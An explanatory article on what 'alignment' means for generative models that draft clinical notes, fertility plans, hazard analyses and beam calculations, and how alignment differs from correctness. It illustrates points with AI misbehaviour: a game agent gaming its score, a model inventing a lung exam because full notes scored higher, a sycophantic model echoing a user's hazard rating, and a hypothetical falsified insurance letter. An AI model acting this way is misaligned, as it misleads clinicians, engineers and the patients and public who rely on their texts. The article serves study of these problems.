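# Alignment of Generative Models for Clinical and Engineering Text: What It Means and What It Guarantees

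## Domain-specific generators and how they are trained

A domain-specific generator is a generative AI model adapted to produce the working texts of one profession, such as a clinic's visit notes and treatment plans or an engineering office's hazard analyses and structural calculations. Most of these generators begin as general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT. Developers then train them further, build software around them, or do both. They also tend to call the result "aligned" with expert preferences or human values, meaning roughly that the model does what somebody wants from it. An aligned model does not necessarily write correct texts, which is especially important where an error can injure someone.

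Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 77% used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded visits, at 73% of hospitals, while 34% generated discharge summaries. A hospital counts as a user in such a survey even if few of its doctors use the tool, and the figures for individual doctors are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Of 1,003 British general practitioners who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* in August 2025, 14% used a tool that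 drafts notes from the consultation and another 39% planned to adopt one soon. There is less evidence on the use of these tools in engineering. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, describe earlier work on language models in safety-critical engineering as mostly case studies and single systems.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that computes, for any text, the probability of each token that could come next. Tokens are mostly words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 100,000 of them, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. The user's request is the beginning of the text that the program continues.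 A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce different answers.

The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability of the token that came next. This procedure rewards plausible text without checking whether it is true. A model that has processed thousands of discharge letters will therefore give a high probability to a plausible dose, which is often, though not always, the right one.

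### From general model to domain generator

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) document one such conversion in unusual detail in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*. They build the Aloe models from two open general models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and describe separately the stages that developers can combine.

Continued pre-training continues next-token prediction on papers, guidelines and other domain text. It changes the content of the model's answers but not their style. The Aloe team skipped this step, which it considered ineffective, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on questions paired with good answers and only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The team then merged the parameters of several model variants and trained the merged model on preferences, largely to make it refuse dangerous requests.

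Retrieval happens when the model is used and does not change its parameters. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and places them before it, so the model continues a text that already contains, for instance, the current guideline. On multiple-choice medical exams, the general 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 67.2% and its Aloe version 67.9%. With a retrieval pipeline that also pooled twenty runs per question, the Aloe version reached 77.5%. The Qwen-based models gained more from training than the Llama model did, at two to three points. These results are weak evidence about working texts, because multiple-choice questions are very different from clinic notes and the pipeline mixes two techniques, but they suggest that a fair part of a domain generator's performance can come from outside the trained model.

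Makers also write standing instructions, such as a note template or a rule against guessing missing values, which the software puts before every request. They also build the software, which may transcribe speech, pull laboratory results from the record, or reject a draft that has an empty field. In structural engineering, the language model can write input that the software passes to a solver, which does the arithmetic. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) lists solvers that engineers commonly use, including OpenSees, Ansys and SAP2000, all of which divide a structure into small elements and compute the forces across them.

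### The signals that training uses

Any further training needs a signal that marks some outputs as better than others. Developers can choose from several signals and often use one after another.

The simplest training signal is an example answer. An expert writes the text that a good practitioner would produce, or a team takes it from existing files, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model assigns to that text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) calls this an indirect route to quality, since the training scores one token at a time and never the finished answer as a whole.

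To collect preference data, a judge, usually a person but sometimes another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For a long document, this takes far less time than writing a good example, but the mark does not record the judge's reasons.

Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on such comparisons to give each answer a single score predicting how much judges would like it. The reward model can then score far more answers than any judge could read. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The generator may still learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

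Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator produces several answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Training makes answers that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used groups of five in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*. GRPO does not specify how to score the answers, so the developer chooses the scoring method.

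Developers call a reward verifiable when a program computes it. The program may be a test suite for code, a structural solver, or a simple comparison with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such rewards as often less noisy than human preferences, but possibly rare, because a model may seldom find a correct answer to a hard problem. These rewards also tend to capture only a narrow notion of quality.

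A rubric is a list of written criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. Medicine had rubrics before generative AI. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the PDQI-9, which grades physicians' notes on nine questions. One question is whether the note is organized so that a reader can follow the patient's clinical course, which no solver could check.

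Verifiable rewards are best suited to engineering calculations and are harder to apply to design. *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) argues that the obstacle is how engineers store their designs. A digital building model records where the pipes and walls are, so checking software flags any pipe that crosses a wall, even if the designer intended it. Reviewing a design takes hours to weeks, whereas a software test takes milliseconds to minutes. Song proposes writing designs as text that a program can check. A prototype runs 64 rules on a rack of telecom equipment in under 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for training, but a rack is much simpler than a building. The larger claim that storage, rather than model ability, is the bottleneck remains a hypothesis.

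Every signal of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. Liu and colleagues, in their infertility study, wanted good treatment plans. Their GRPO reward compared four fields of each generated plan with the plan the physician had charted: the type of infertility, the reproductive technique, the protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of the stimulating hormone. A dose within 25 international units of the charted one earned full marks. The reward left out the initial diagnosis and the reasoning that physicians read when they decide whether to trust the rest of the plan. The team sensibly excluded the diagnosis because it runs to long sentences, which a program cannot simply match, but as a result a model's score can rise while its diagnoses get no better, or get worse. The charted plan is also a proxy, since it records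 what one physician decided and not how the patient fared.

### Four working texts

Clinic notes are the most common of these texts. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes ambient documentation systems, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a structured note for the electronic health record. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, and the note is later read by other doctors, nurses, the billing office and sometimes the patient. If a patient says she stopped her blood thinner last week but the draft lists it as a current medicine, the draft contains a hallucination, which is content that the source does not support. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy she mentioned, that is an omission. The next prescriber may act on either error, having not heard the conversation.

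For a fertility treatment plan, the generator proposes decisions as well as reporting facts. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, it takes nine items from the record, including age, weight, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and medical history, and produces five: infertility type, initial diagnosis, one of eleven variants of assisted reproduction, one of twelve stimulation protocols, and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that brings several eggs to maturity. A specialist in reproductive medicine signs the plan, and the nurses, the laboratory and the patient work from it. A poor plan can waste a treatment cycle and the money and hope put into it, or cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, which can become severe. According to *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), even minute variations in a protocol can lead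 to significant adverse outcomes.

Carmakers and their suppliers write a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in the design of a vehicle system, under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers look for ways in which a function can go wrong, often with guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applied "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent" to each function of a driverless depot vehicle and identified eight hazards. The engineers then place the malfunction in a driving situation. For example, the motor might deliver unrequested torque while a car is moving through a car park at 10 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing ahead. They assess how badly someone could be hurt (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure), and whether the driver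 or the pedestrian could still avoid the accident (controllability).

A table in the standard converts these three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The conversion is mechanical, but the ratings are judgements, and an error in one carries through to the result. The worst combination gives D, and lowering any one rating by a single class gives C. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the level determines how rigorous the methods must be in all later development. Certified functional-safety engineers produced the analyses that Wu and colleagues collected, working in workshops, and the engineers' colleagues then reviewed them. A safety manager typically signs each analysis, and the engineers who write the detailed safety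 requirements read it. A wrong rating endangers people in the car or in front of it.

The beam calculation is the shortest of the four and the easiest to check. If a beam spans six metres between two supports and carries a load of 20 kilonewtons, about two tonnes, in the middle, each support takes half the load. The bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, peaks at 30 kilonewton-metres. If the beam instead projects two metres beyond one support and the same load hangs from the free end, the moment over that support is 40 kilonewton-metres. This moment bends the beam the other way, so a concrete beam needs its main steel near the top instead of the bottom. A draft that reuses the reasoning for the ordinary span will look tidy but put the steel in the wrong place, and an error in the calculation can make a floor collapse. A licensed structural engineer signs the calculation,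 and a checking engineer, the building authority and the contractor read it.

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reports testing Llama-3.3 70B on such problems 500 times for each position of the load. With a single point load on a beam between two supports, the model was right in 87.1% of runs on average. Loads on the overhanging part produced a distinctly different pattern of reliability. Llama-3.3 70B is now an old model, and newer ones are generally better at mathematics, but the repeated runs showed that the same model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same beam, which a single test would not reveal.

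### What makes a domain high-stakes

A high-stakes domain is a field in which an undetected error in a text can seriously harm people who did not write it. Errors in these fields vary greatly in severity. A superfluous sentence in a clinic note wastes a few seconds, while a missing allergy can kill the patient. Engineers who rate a hazard too high make the carmaker pay for unnecessary safety measures, but rating it too low leaves necessary ones out of every car of that model. An accuracy figure that counts each of these as one mistake does not measure how much harm each can do, which is most of what matters.

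Fluent text also makes errors hard to see. Wu and colleagues gave nine current models the driving situations from real hazard analyses, with three worked examples each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. Wu and colleagues call the hazard narratives plausible, but no model scored above 0.2 for agreement with the engineers' account of how the accident unfolds. The best result on the ASIL rating was 0.261, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally and where 1 is perfect. Croxford and colleagues also list the risk of automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

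The person harmed by an error in generated text is often not the user. An error in a clinical note drafted with the tool can harm the patient, and an error in a hazard analysis can harm a pedestrian who doesn't know the analysis exists. These people did not choose the tool and rarely see its drafts, so they can't correct them. They are also mostly missing from the training signals, because the people who choose the better of two answers are usually experts or paid annotators, who have to estimate the harm to third parties from the text.

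## What it means for a generated text to be aligned, and to be correct

Calling a model aligned means that it fits something, but people disagree about what. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) separates the main candidates: a user's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and moral values. These can differ even for a single request, such as when a hospital doctor asks a model to cut a discharge letter to one page.

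A model that followed the instruction literally could delete everything after the first page, including the list of medicines. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants models to be this literal. His example is an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by circling for points and never finishing the race. A model aligned with the doctor's intention would keep the medicines and shorten the history, because that is evidently what she meant. But an intention can be based on a mistake. For example, she may mean to leave out the follow-up scan because she wrongly believes someone has booked it.

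Gabriel first considers the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals. If the doctor has always deleted the paragraph about home circumstances, the model deletes it too. But many goals could explain the same choices, and past behaviour offers little guidance for rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them. Gabriel therefore considers informed preferences, or what the doctor would want if she were rational and knew the facts, for instance that this patient lives alone and cannot manage stairs. Nobody can observe such preferences directly, so somebody has to decide how to correct the observed ones, and a well-informed person can still want something harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but notes that developers still rely heavily on preferences in practice.

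A person's interests are what is objectively good for her, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel mostly discusses one person with one AI agent, but in a clinic the doctor's interests and the patient's can differ, so somebody also has to decide whose interests count.

In this scheme, values are moral principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) favours them because instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and argues that people need to agree on the principles collectively. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines them more narrowly as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. A doctor applies a value in this sense by choosing plain words so that a frightened patient can follow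 a letter, rather than because they are quicker to type.

Although correctness is not on Gabriel's list, it is part of the goal, because a doctor normally intends to send a correct letter and the patient certainly has an interest in one. A model can have that goal and still write an incorrect letter.

### Four senses of "aligned"

Most uses of the word for language models come close to one of four definitions, which sit at different places in Gabriel's scheme.

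In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, known as **intent alignment**, covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. A model aligned with a doctor has the general goal of doing whatever she wants, and it can be wrong about what that is. If she wants a letter written for another specialist and the model wrongly infers that she wants lay language, it is still aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. Likewise, complete knowledge of drug interactions would make the model a better assistant but no more aligned.

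The main argument for separating alignment from capability in this way is that it helps identify what needs fixing. A model that lacks a fact needs access to it, perhaps through retrieval, while a model that pursues the wrong goal needs different training. Critics reply that the narrow definition moves serious problems from "alignment" to "competence", where they can seem less urgent, even though an overdose harms the patient just as much when its cause is a missing fact. Some prefer to call a system aligned only if it achieves what people want.

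It is also unclear what "trying" means for a program that computes the probability of the next token. The training objective does not settle this, since training can produce tendencies that differ from what it rewarded. A practical approach is to judge what a model is trying to do by how its output changes from case to case. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous drug combination, and someone then adds the missing information about the interaction to the request. If the model drops the drug, lack of information probably explains the error. If it keeps the drug because the doctor sounded keen on it, some other tendency is shaping the text. The test gives evidence but not proof, since the model may have dropped the drug only because the added line made the user sound doubtful.

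**Agreement with expressed preferences** is what developers most often train. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out to align models with the intentions of users. In practice they hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank several answers to the same prompt. A reward model then learned a score *r* for each answer, such that the difference between two scores gives the chance that a contractor prefers one answer to the other:

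$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the chance that a contractor prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the score only where the contractors recognise and reward it. The main measure of success is how often people prefer the trained model's answers, and contractors preferred those of the largest trained model, InstructGPT, 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3.

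Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. They also stated their preferences on request, and Gabriel's scheme distinguishes such preferences from revealed ones. For example, a contractor can prefer one dosing plan to another without having to take the drug.

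*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, defines alignment as being **helpful, honest and harmless**. According to its appendix, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests, an honest one always tries to convey accurate information and avoid deceiving them, and a harmless one always tries to avoid harming them. This is closest to what Gabriel calls interests. This definition rests on a more abstract idea, that alignment is the degree to which two agents rank possible outcomes in the same order. The paper concedes in a footnote that even a maximally aligned agent can fail because of a mistaken belief about the world.

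The definition's main practical advantage is that anyone can test an assistant against it with almost any question. Its weakness is that the three criteria can conflict. Askell and colleagues give the example of an honest remark that hurts someone's feelings. A 2022 follow-up paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the definition pragmatic and raises the concern that such training may align models only "on the surface".

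In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose **conformity to role norms** as the target of alignment, instead of preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of what someone preferred leaves out most of what mattered. Preferences also change with time and context. Pooled ratings don't distinguish a judgement about one norm from an overall preference. For example, an engineer who marks one of two hazard analyses as better may be responding only to its layout.

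Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For a system with a narrow job, the standards are specific to the task, context or role. For example, an analyst who rates the hazard of unrequested torque in a car park has to derive severity, exposure and controllability from the driving situation, whatever rating the project manager hopes for. Like Gabriel's values, role norms can therefore override what the user wants, but they cover only one job.

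Professions already have many such standards, so this sense suits clinical and engineering texts. But standards can be out of date or fail to cover a case, and no profession has long experience of what readers should be able to expect from a drafting program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis.

### What a text can get right or wrong

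A professional text can be correct in several ways, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

Faithfulness is agreement with the source that the text is meant to report, while factual accuracy is agreement with the world. Suppose a patient takes 10 milligrams of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but a clerk has typed "daily" into the record. A summary that copies "10 mg daily" is faithful but inaccurate, and a patient who followed it could die. If a model silently changes the entry to "weekly" because people usually take the drug that way for arthritis, the summary is accurate but unfaithful. The change helps here, but in another record the unusual dose may be deliberate, and the reader cannot see that the model altered it. A better summary would copy the entry and flag it as a possible error.

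Faithfulness is easier to check, because the source is at hand. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Both models are now very old, but the measure still illustrates how faithfulness differs from correctness, because a model could score perfectly on it and reproduce every error in the record.

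Completeness means that the text contains everything the task requires. A blank page is faithful because it makes no unsupported claims, but it is not complete. This is one reason to check the two properties separately, as the AI company Reflection AI did when it trained Beam, a general-purpose model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one automated judge that checks whether an answer deals with every part of the request, and another that checks whether the documents support every claim. What a text must contain depends on its purpose. A patient's pregnancy may not matter in a letter about a broken finger, but leaving it out of a request for a CT scan is dangerous.

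Reasoning is valid when its conclusions follow from its premises. For the six-metre beam with 20 kilonewtons in the middle, the correct peak moment was 30 kilonewton-metres. A draft could apply the formula for a load spread evenly along the beam, which gives 15, and then double the result "because there are two supports", which no rule of mechanics justifies. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right, but a colleague who reuses the method on a beam that does carry an evenly spread load will get twice the true moment. A valid calculation can also give the wrong moment for the beam that the contractor will build if it takes the span from a superseded drawing.

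Pitkäranta (2025), in *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models*, builds this distinction into a test. Nordic health systems use a shared set of rules to sort hospital stays into payment groups. On full cases, an answer is scored as correct only if it gives both the right group and the specific rule that assigns it, so lucky guesses at the group do not count. The best model, GPT-5 Thinking, answered all 13 questions about individual rules but solved only 7 of the 13 full cases. Later models may well do better, but this gap is a reason not to assume that a model can combine facts just because it does well when tested on them separately.

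A text is fit for a decision if it gives the reader the information required to make it. A correct calculation showing that a floor beam is strong enough does not help a reader who needs to know whether the floor will sag too much for a laboratory instrument. A slightly inaccurate text can still be fit for its purpose. For example, a load estimate that is 10% too high may be adequate for choosing a preliminary beam size.

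This property is the hardest to put into a rubric. When preparing professional tasks for Beam, Reflection AI ran two automated judges on the same finished documents. One checked whether a document met the written criteria, and the other checked whether it achieved the professional objective. Where they disagreed, the team suspected that the task was poorly specified or that a model could exploit its criteria. This check is sensible, but the second judge is also a model and can misread the objective.

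### Four combinations

Whether a model is aligned and whether its text is correct are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. In the examples below, "aligned" means intent-aligned.

A model prepares the medicine list for a discharge letter and finds two different doses of a blood thinner in the record. It uses the dose in the latest signed order, which is the one the patient takes, and points out the conflict. The doctor wanted an accurate list and got one, so the model is aligned and the text is correct.

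In another case, a doctor asks for a treatment plan for a patient who has a chest infection and is allergic to penicillin. The model proposes clarithromycin, a common alternative, but the patient also takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the combination can destroy muscle tissue and damage the kidneys. The plan is wrong, but the model is aligned, because it aims to produce the safe plan that the doctor wants and would have chosen another antibiotic if it had had information about the interaction.

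A generated text can also be correct without being aligned. Suppose an engineer working on a hazard analysis tells the model that she expects a certain hazard to be rated B, then asks for an independent rating. The model's training has made it prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, and it returns B. Her reviewers later confirm that B is right, but the model would have returned C if she had guessed C. It did not give her the independent rating she asked for, and she wrongly believes that she has a second opinion.

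Finally, suppose nobody examined a patient's lungs, but a model drafting the clinic note writes "lungs clear" in the examination section because notes with every field filled scored higher in training. The note is wrong, and the model wrote what its training rewarded instead of what the doctor wanted.

The four senses of alignment judge these cases differently.

| Case | Intent alignment | Expressed preferences | Helpful, honest, harmless | Role norms |
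|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine list with the conflict flagged (correct) | Aligned | Aligned, unless the judge likes a cleaner letter better | Aligned | Aligned |
| Missed drug interaction (incorrect) | Aligned | Depends on whether the judge knows of the interaction | Aligned if trying to be accurate is enough | Not aligned if the role requires an interaction check |
| Echoed hazard rating (correct) | Not aligned | Probably aligned, since the engineer likes the answer | Not aligned | Not aligned, since the rating was not independent |
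| Invented lung examination (incorrect) | Not aligned | Aligned if the judge sees only the note | Not aligned | Not aligned |

The verdicts in the preference column vary most because they depend on what each judge knows and likes. If a note reports a lung exam that never happened, a judge who reads only the finished note cannot tell, and may well prefer it to an accurate note that leaves the exam out.

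Intent alignment has a similar weakness in the case of the echoed rating. The verdict holds only if the engineer wanted an independent check. If she wanted reassurance, a model that echoed her did what she wanted, and we would have to appeal to her interests or the norms of her profession to say what was wrong with it. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar habit with a worse outcome in InstructGPT. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories.

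Role norms come closest to correctness because professional standards require many of the checks that catch errors. But these standards require care, which can't prevent every error. If nobody had yet discovered the interaction between the two drugs, a plan that followed every prescribing standard would still have harmed the patient.

### How people use the word now

Recent papers disagree on whether alignment includes correctness. Reflection AI counts it as part of alignment. The company trained one version of its model specifically to adhere to human values, including safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. Accuracy here covers factual claims, faithfulness to the input and calibrated confidence, and the company ranks it below safety, level with instruction-following and above helpfulness. By this definition, a wrong dose is an alignment failure. Reflection AI also warns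 that these aims can conflict and that making a model more helpful can make it less accurate. For example, a doctor who asks for a complete family history from a thin record gets a more satisfying answer from a model that fills the gaps.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, also treat alignment as adherence to a list, here 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. They write scenarios in which two values conflict, and a language model scores how far the tested model's choice followed one of them. The model's alignment with that value is the average of these scores, between 0 and 1. This can show whether a model puts candour before comfort, but not whether its candid statements are true. The study also supports treating each value separately, since training a model on one value changes how closely it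 follows others. The paper cites earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to give problematic advice.

Pitkäranta, writing about hospital payments, distinguishes alignment from correctness. He describes alignment as a match between a model's behaviour and both human values and the organisation's objectives, and divides the problem in two. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective that developers specified captures what people want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective, especially on inputs unlike those in training. He measures correctness by an exact match with the official answer.

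A hospital that reads "aligned with expert preferences" in a product description learns little until the maker says what it measured. The phrase could mean that physicians preferred the model's notes to another model's, or that someone checked every dose against the record.

### Why honesty does not include being right

The definition of alignment that requires honesty seems the most likely to entail correctness. Askell and colleagues state that requirement in two ways. In their main text, an honest AI should at the most basic level "give accurate information", while in the appendix it always tries to convey accurate information. The first wording makes every factual error a breach of honesty. Under the second, which matches the ordinary meaning of the word, an AI can be honest and still be wrong, like a witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car.

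Honesty in the ordinary sense means saying what one believes, whereas accuracy means saying what is true. Ouyang and colleagues could not measure their models' honesty, because they would have had to compare a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they could not infer. They instead measured truthfulness by testing whether the model's statements were true, and added that their two tests captured only a small part of it. A good result on such tests is evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can make true statements without any tendency to avoid deceiving people, as the echoed hazard rating shows.

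Askell and colleagues also ask for models to be calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a thousand doses, each with 99% confidence, about ten of them are wrong. Calibration describes the whole set of answers, so it cannot show which ten. Calibrated confidence can help a reviewer decide which doses to check first, but not when every dose has the same confidence, as here.

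To train Beam to be honest, Reflection AI asked it short factual questions and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward for answering is also *p*, so answering is better than declining only when *p* is above 0.5. That threshold is suitable for a quiz but would be reckless for drug doses. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 95% likely to be right would have to set the reward for declining at 0.95.

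Before the training, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions that it declined when it reasoned briefly. After the training, it did so for 12%. Reflection AI found that the gain consisted of fewer wrong answers, not more right ones, because the training changed when the model answered without changing what it knew.

To decline to answer, a model also needs some internal sign of uncertainty. If its information about a drug is patchy, honesty training can teach it to disclose this. But if it has learned that clarithromycin is a standard alternative to penicillin and has learned nothing about simvastatin, it may recommend clarithromycin with full confidence and without being deceptive.

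## Whose goals and values a clinical or engineering generator should serve

The people who depend on a professional text often want different things from it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe patients who want to understand their disease and insurers who check clinical records before they authorise payment. The doctor wants to finish the paperwork, and the hospital that bought the tool wants to be paid and to avoid lawsuits. In engineering, the client pays for the report, the engineer signs it, and the public uses the building. Usually one accurate text serves all of them. When it cannot, the developer has to decide whose wishes or interests the model should serve.

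### Two cases

A patient has had back pain for three weeks. Her insurer pays for an MRI only after six weeks of treatment, or sooner if she has a sign of nerve damage such as weakness in a leg. Her record shows normal strength, but her doctor is worried and asks the generator for a letter that reports "progressive leg weakness".

A model that serves the user's preference writes the false letter. The user's employer, the hospital, may have told the model to make the strongest case for approval without saying that the case must be true, or it may require letters to match the record because it fears a fraud investigation. The letter could help or harm the patient. She may get her scan sooner, but a surgeon who later reads about the weakness could take it as a reason to operate. The letter also affects other policyholders, who pay for scans that doctors obtain this way.

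The norms of the doctor's role rule out the false statement. The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics require physicians to "be honest in all professional interactions" and, when caring for a patient, to "regard responsibility to the patient as paramount". Some doctors might read the second duty as permission to exaggerate, but a letter can satisfy both duties by describing how the pain limits the patient, explaining why the doctor suspects something serious, and asking for an exception to the six-week rule. The model should offer that draft, note that the record shows normal strength, and ask whether the doctor has examined the patient again. If he found weakness this morning, the letter should report it.

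In the second case, an engineering firm has inspected a block of flats and lets the owner comment on the report through its drafting tool. The draft states that corrosion has left the balconies too weak to use and that residents must stay off them until a contractor repairs them. The owner, who is trying to sell the building, asks the tool to call the corrosion "surface wear" and to recommend monitoring.

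The owner is the user, and following his preference would mean using the softer wording. The firm may have instructed the tool to accept clients' comments on style, but it probably did not imagine a client using them to change a finding. The residents need an accurate and timely warning. A needless closure would also harm them, so the most alarming wording is not necessarily best for them.

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to write truthful reports. Under these rules, the tool may simplify the language or add the cost of repairs, but it has to keep the finding, its severity and the instruction to close the balconies.

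The same code requires engineers to notify their client or employer, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life. Giving a drafting tool this whole duty would be risky, because it has not inspected the balconies and may have no record of whom the engineer has already warned. It would be safer for the tool to send the owner's request to the engineer who will sign the report. A professional's norms therefore cannot be applied to a tool unchanged, and somebody has to work out what they require of it.

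### The argument for professional norms

One reason to make the profession's norms the target is that people rely on these texts to meet them. An insurer pays because a doctor has reported a finding, and a buyer trusts an inspection report because an engineer signed it. The generator has no professional duties, but the person who signs its text does. If a draft violates those duties, a careful signer can't use it, and a signer in a hurry could miss the problem and put people at risk.

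The next step in the argument is that many of the people affected have no say in what the model writes. A model that served only its user or the firm that deployed it would protect these people only when the user or the firm wanted it to. The law gives them some protection, but often only after they have been harmed.

Finally, the argument rests on the premise that professions have weighed these competing interests better than anyone else who might set the target. They have done so publicly, over decades, and with experience of cases that went wrong. A tired doctor at the end of a clinic hasn't deliberated in this way, and a software company usually has less expertise and less authority to decide. This premise is the most doubtful one, because a profession's code can be old and public and still be wrong.

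If the premises hold, the generator should follow professional norms when they conflict with the wishes of the user or the employer, and follow those wishes otherwise. The doctor can still choose the length, tone and language of the letter.

Professional codes can give a model some guidance, though critics can object that they are too vague. The American Medical Association's Principles cover all of medicine in nine short statements. These are precise enough to exclude the false letter, but a duty of compassion does not determine how to word a bad prognosis. Professions add detail through clinical guidelines, technical standards and rulings on individual cases. Where detail is still missing, the developer has to supply it, and may make value judgements that the profession would reject.

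Duties within a code can also conflict. Engineers must protect both their clients' confidentiality and the public's safety, and the word "paramount" gives safety priority when the danger is serious. The medical principles help less when an honest letter would leave a patient without treatment. The model can look for a text that satisfies both duties, as in the MRI case, and otherwise explain the conflict and leave the decision to the doctor. The dilemma remains, but the model would hide it if it simply followed the user's preference.

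Another objection is that codes differ between countries. China's national rules, for example, have long barred clinics from giving fertility treatment to single women, while many American clinics treat them. A developer can apply the rules where the professional practises, because those rules bind whoever signs. This works for drafting, but it does not show which country is right, and a model that always follows local rules will also follow unjust ones.

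Professional codes can protect the profession as well as the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule in the engineering society's code that stopped members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. This is a good reason not to let a profession set the target alone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. It is a weaker reason to reject the duties in the two cases. Engineers who refuse to falsify a finding may lose the client, so that duty is unlikely to be meant to protect their income.

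### Writing the target down

A developer who has chosen a target must then express it in a form that can shape a model. The most general form is a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A patient gives no instructions, so she has no place in this ranking and depends on the rules against harming other people. Anthropic's constitution brings in role norms more directly by instructing the model to consider what a highly ethical and effective professional would do in its position.

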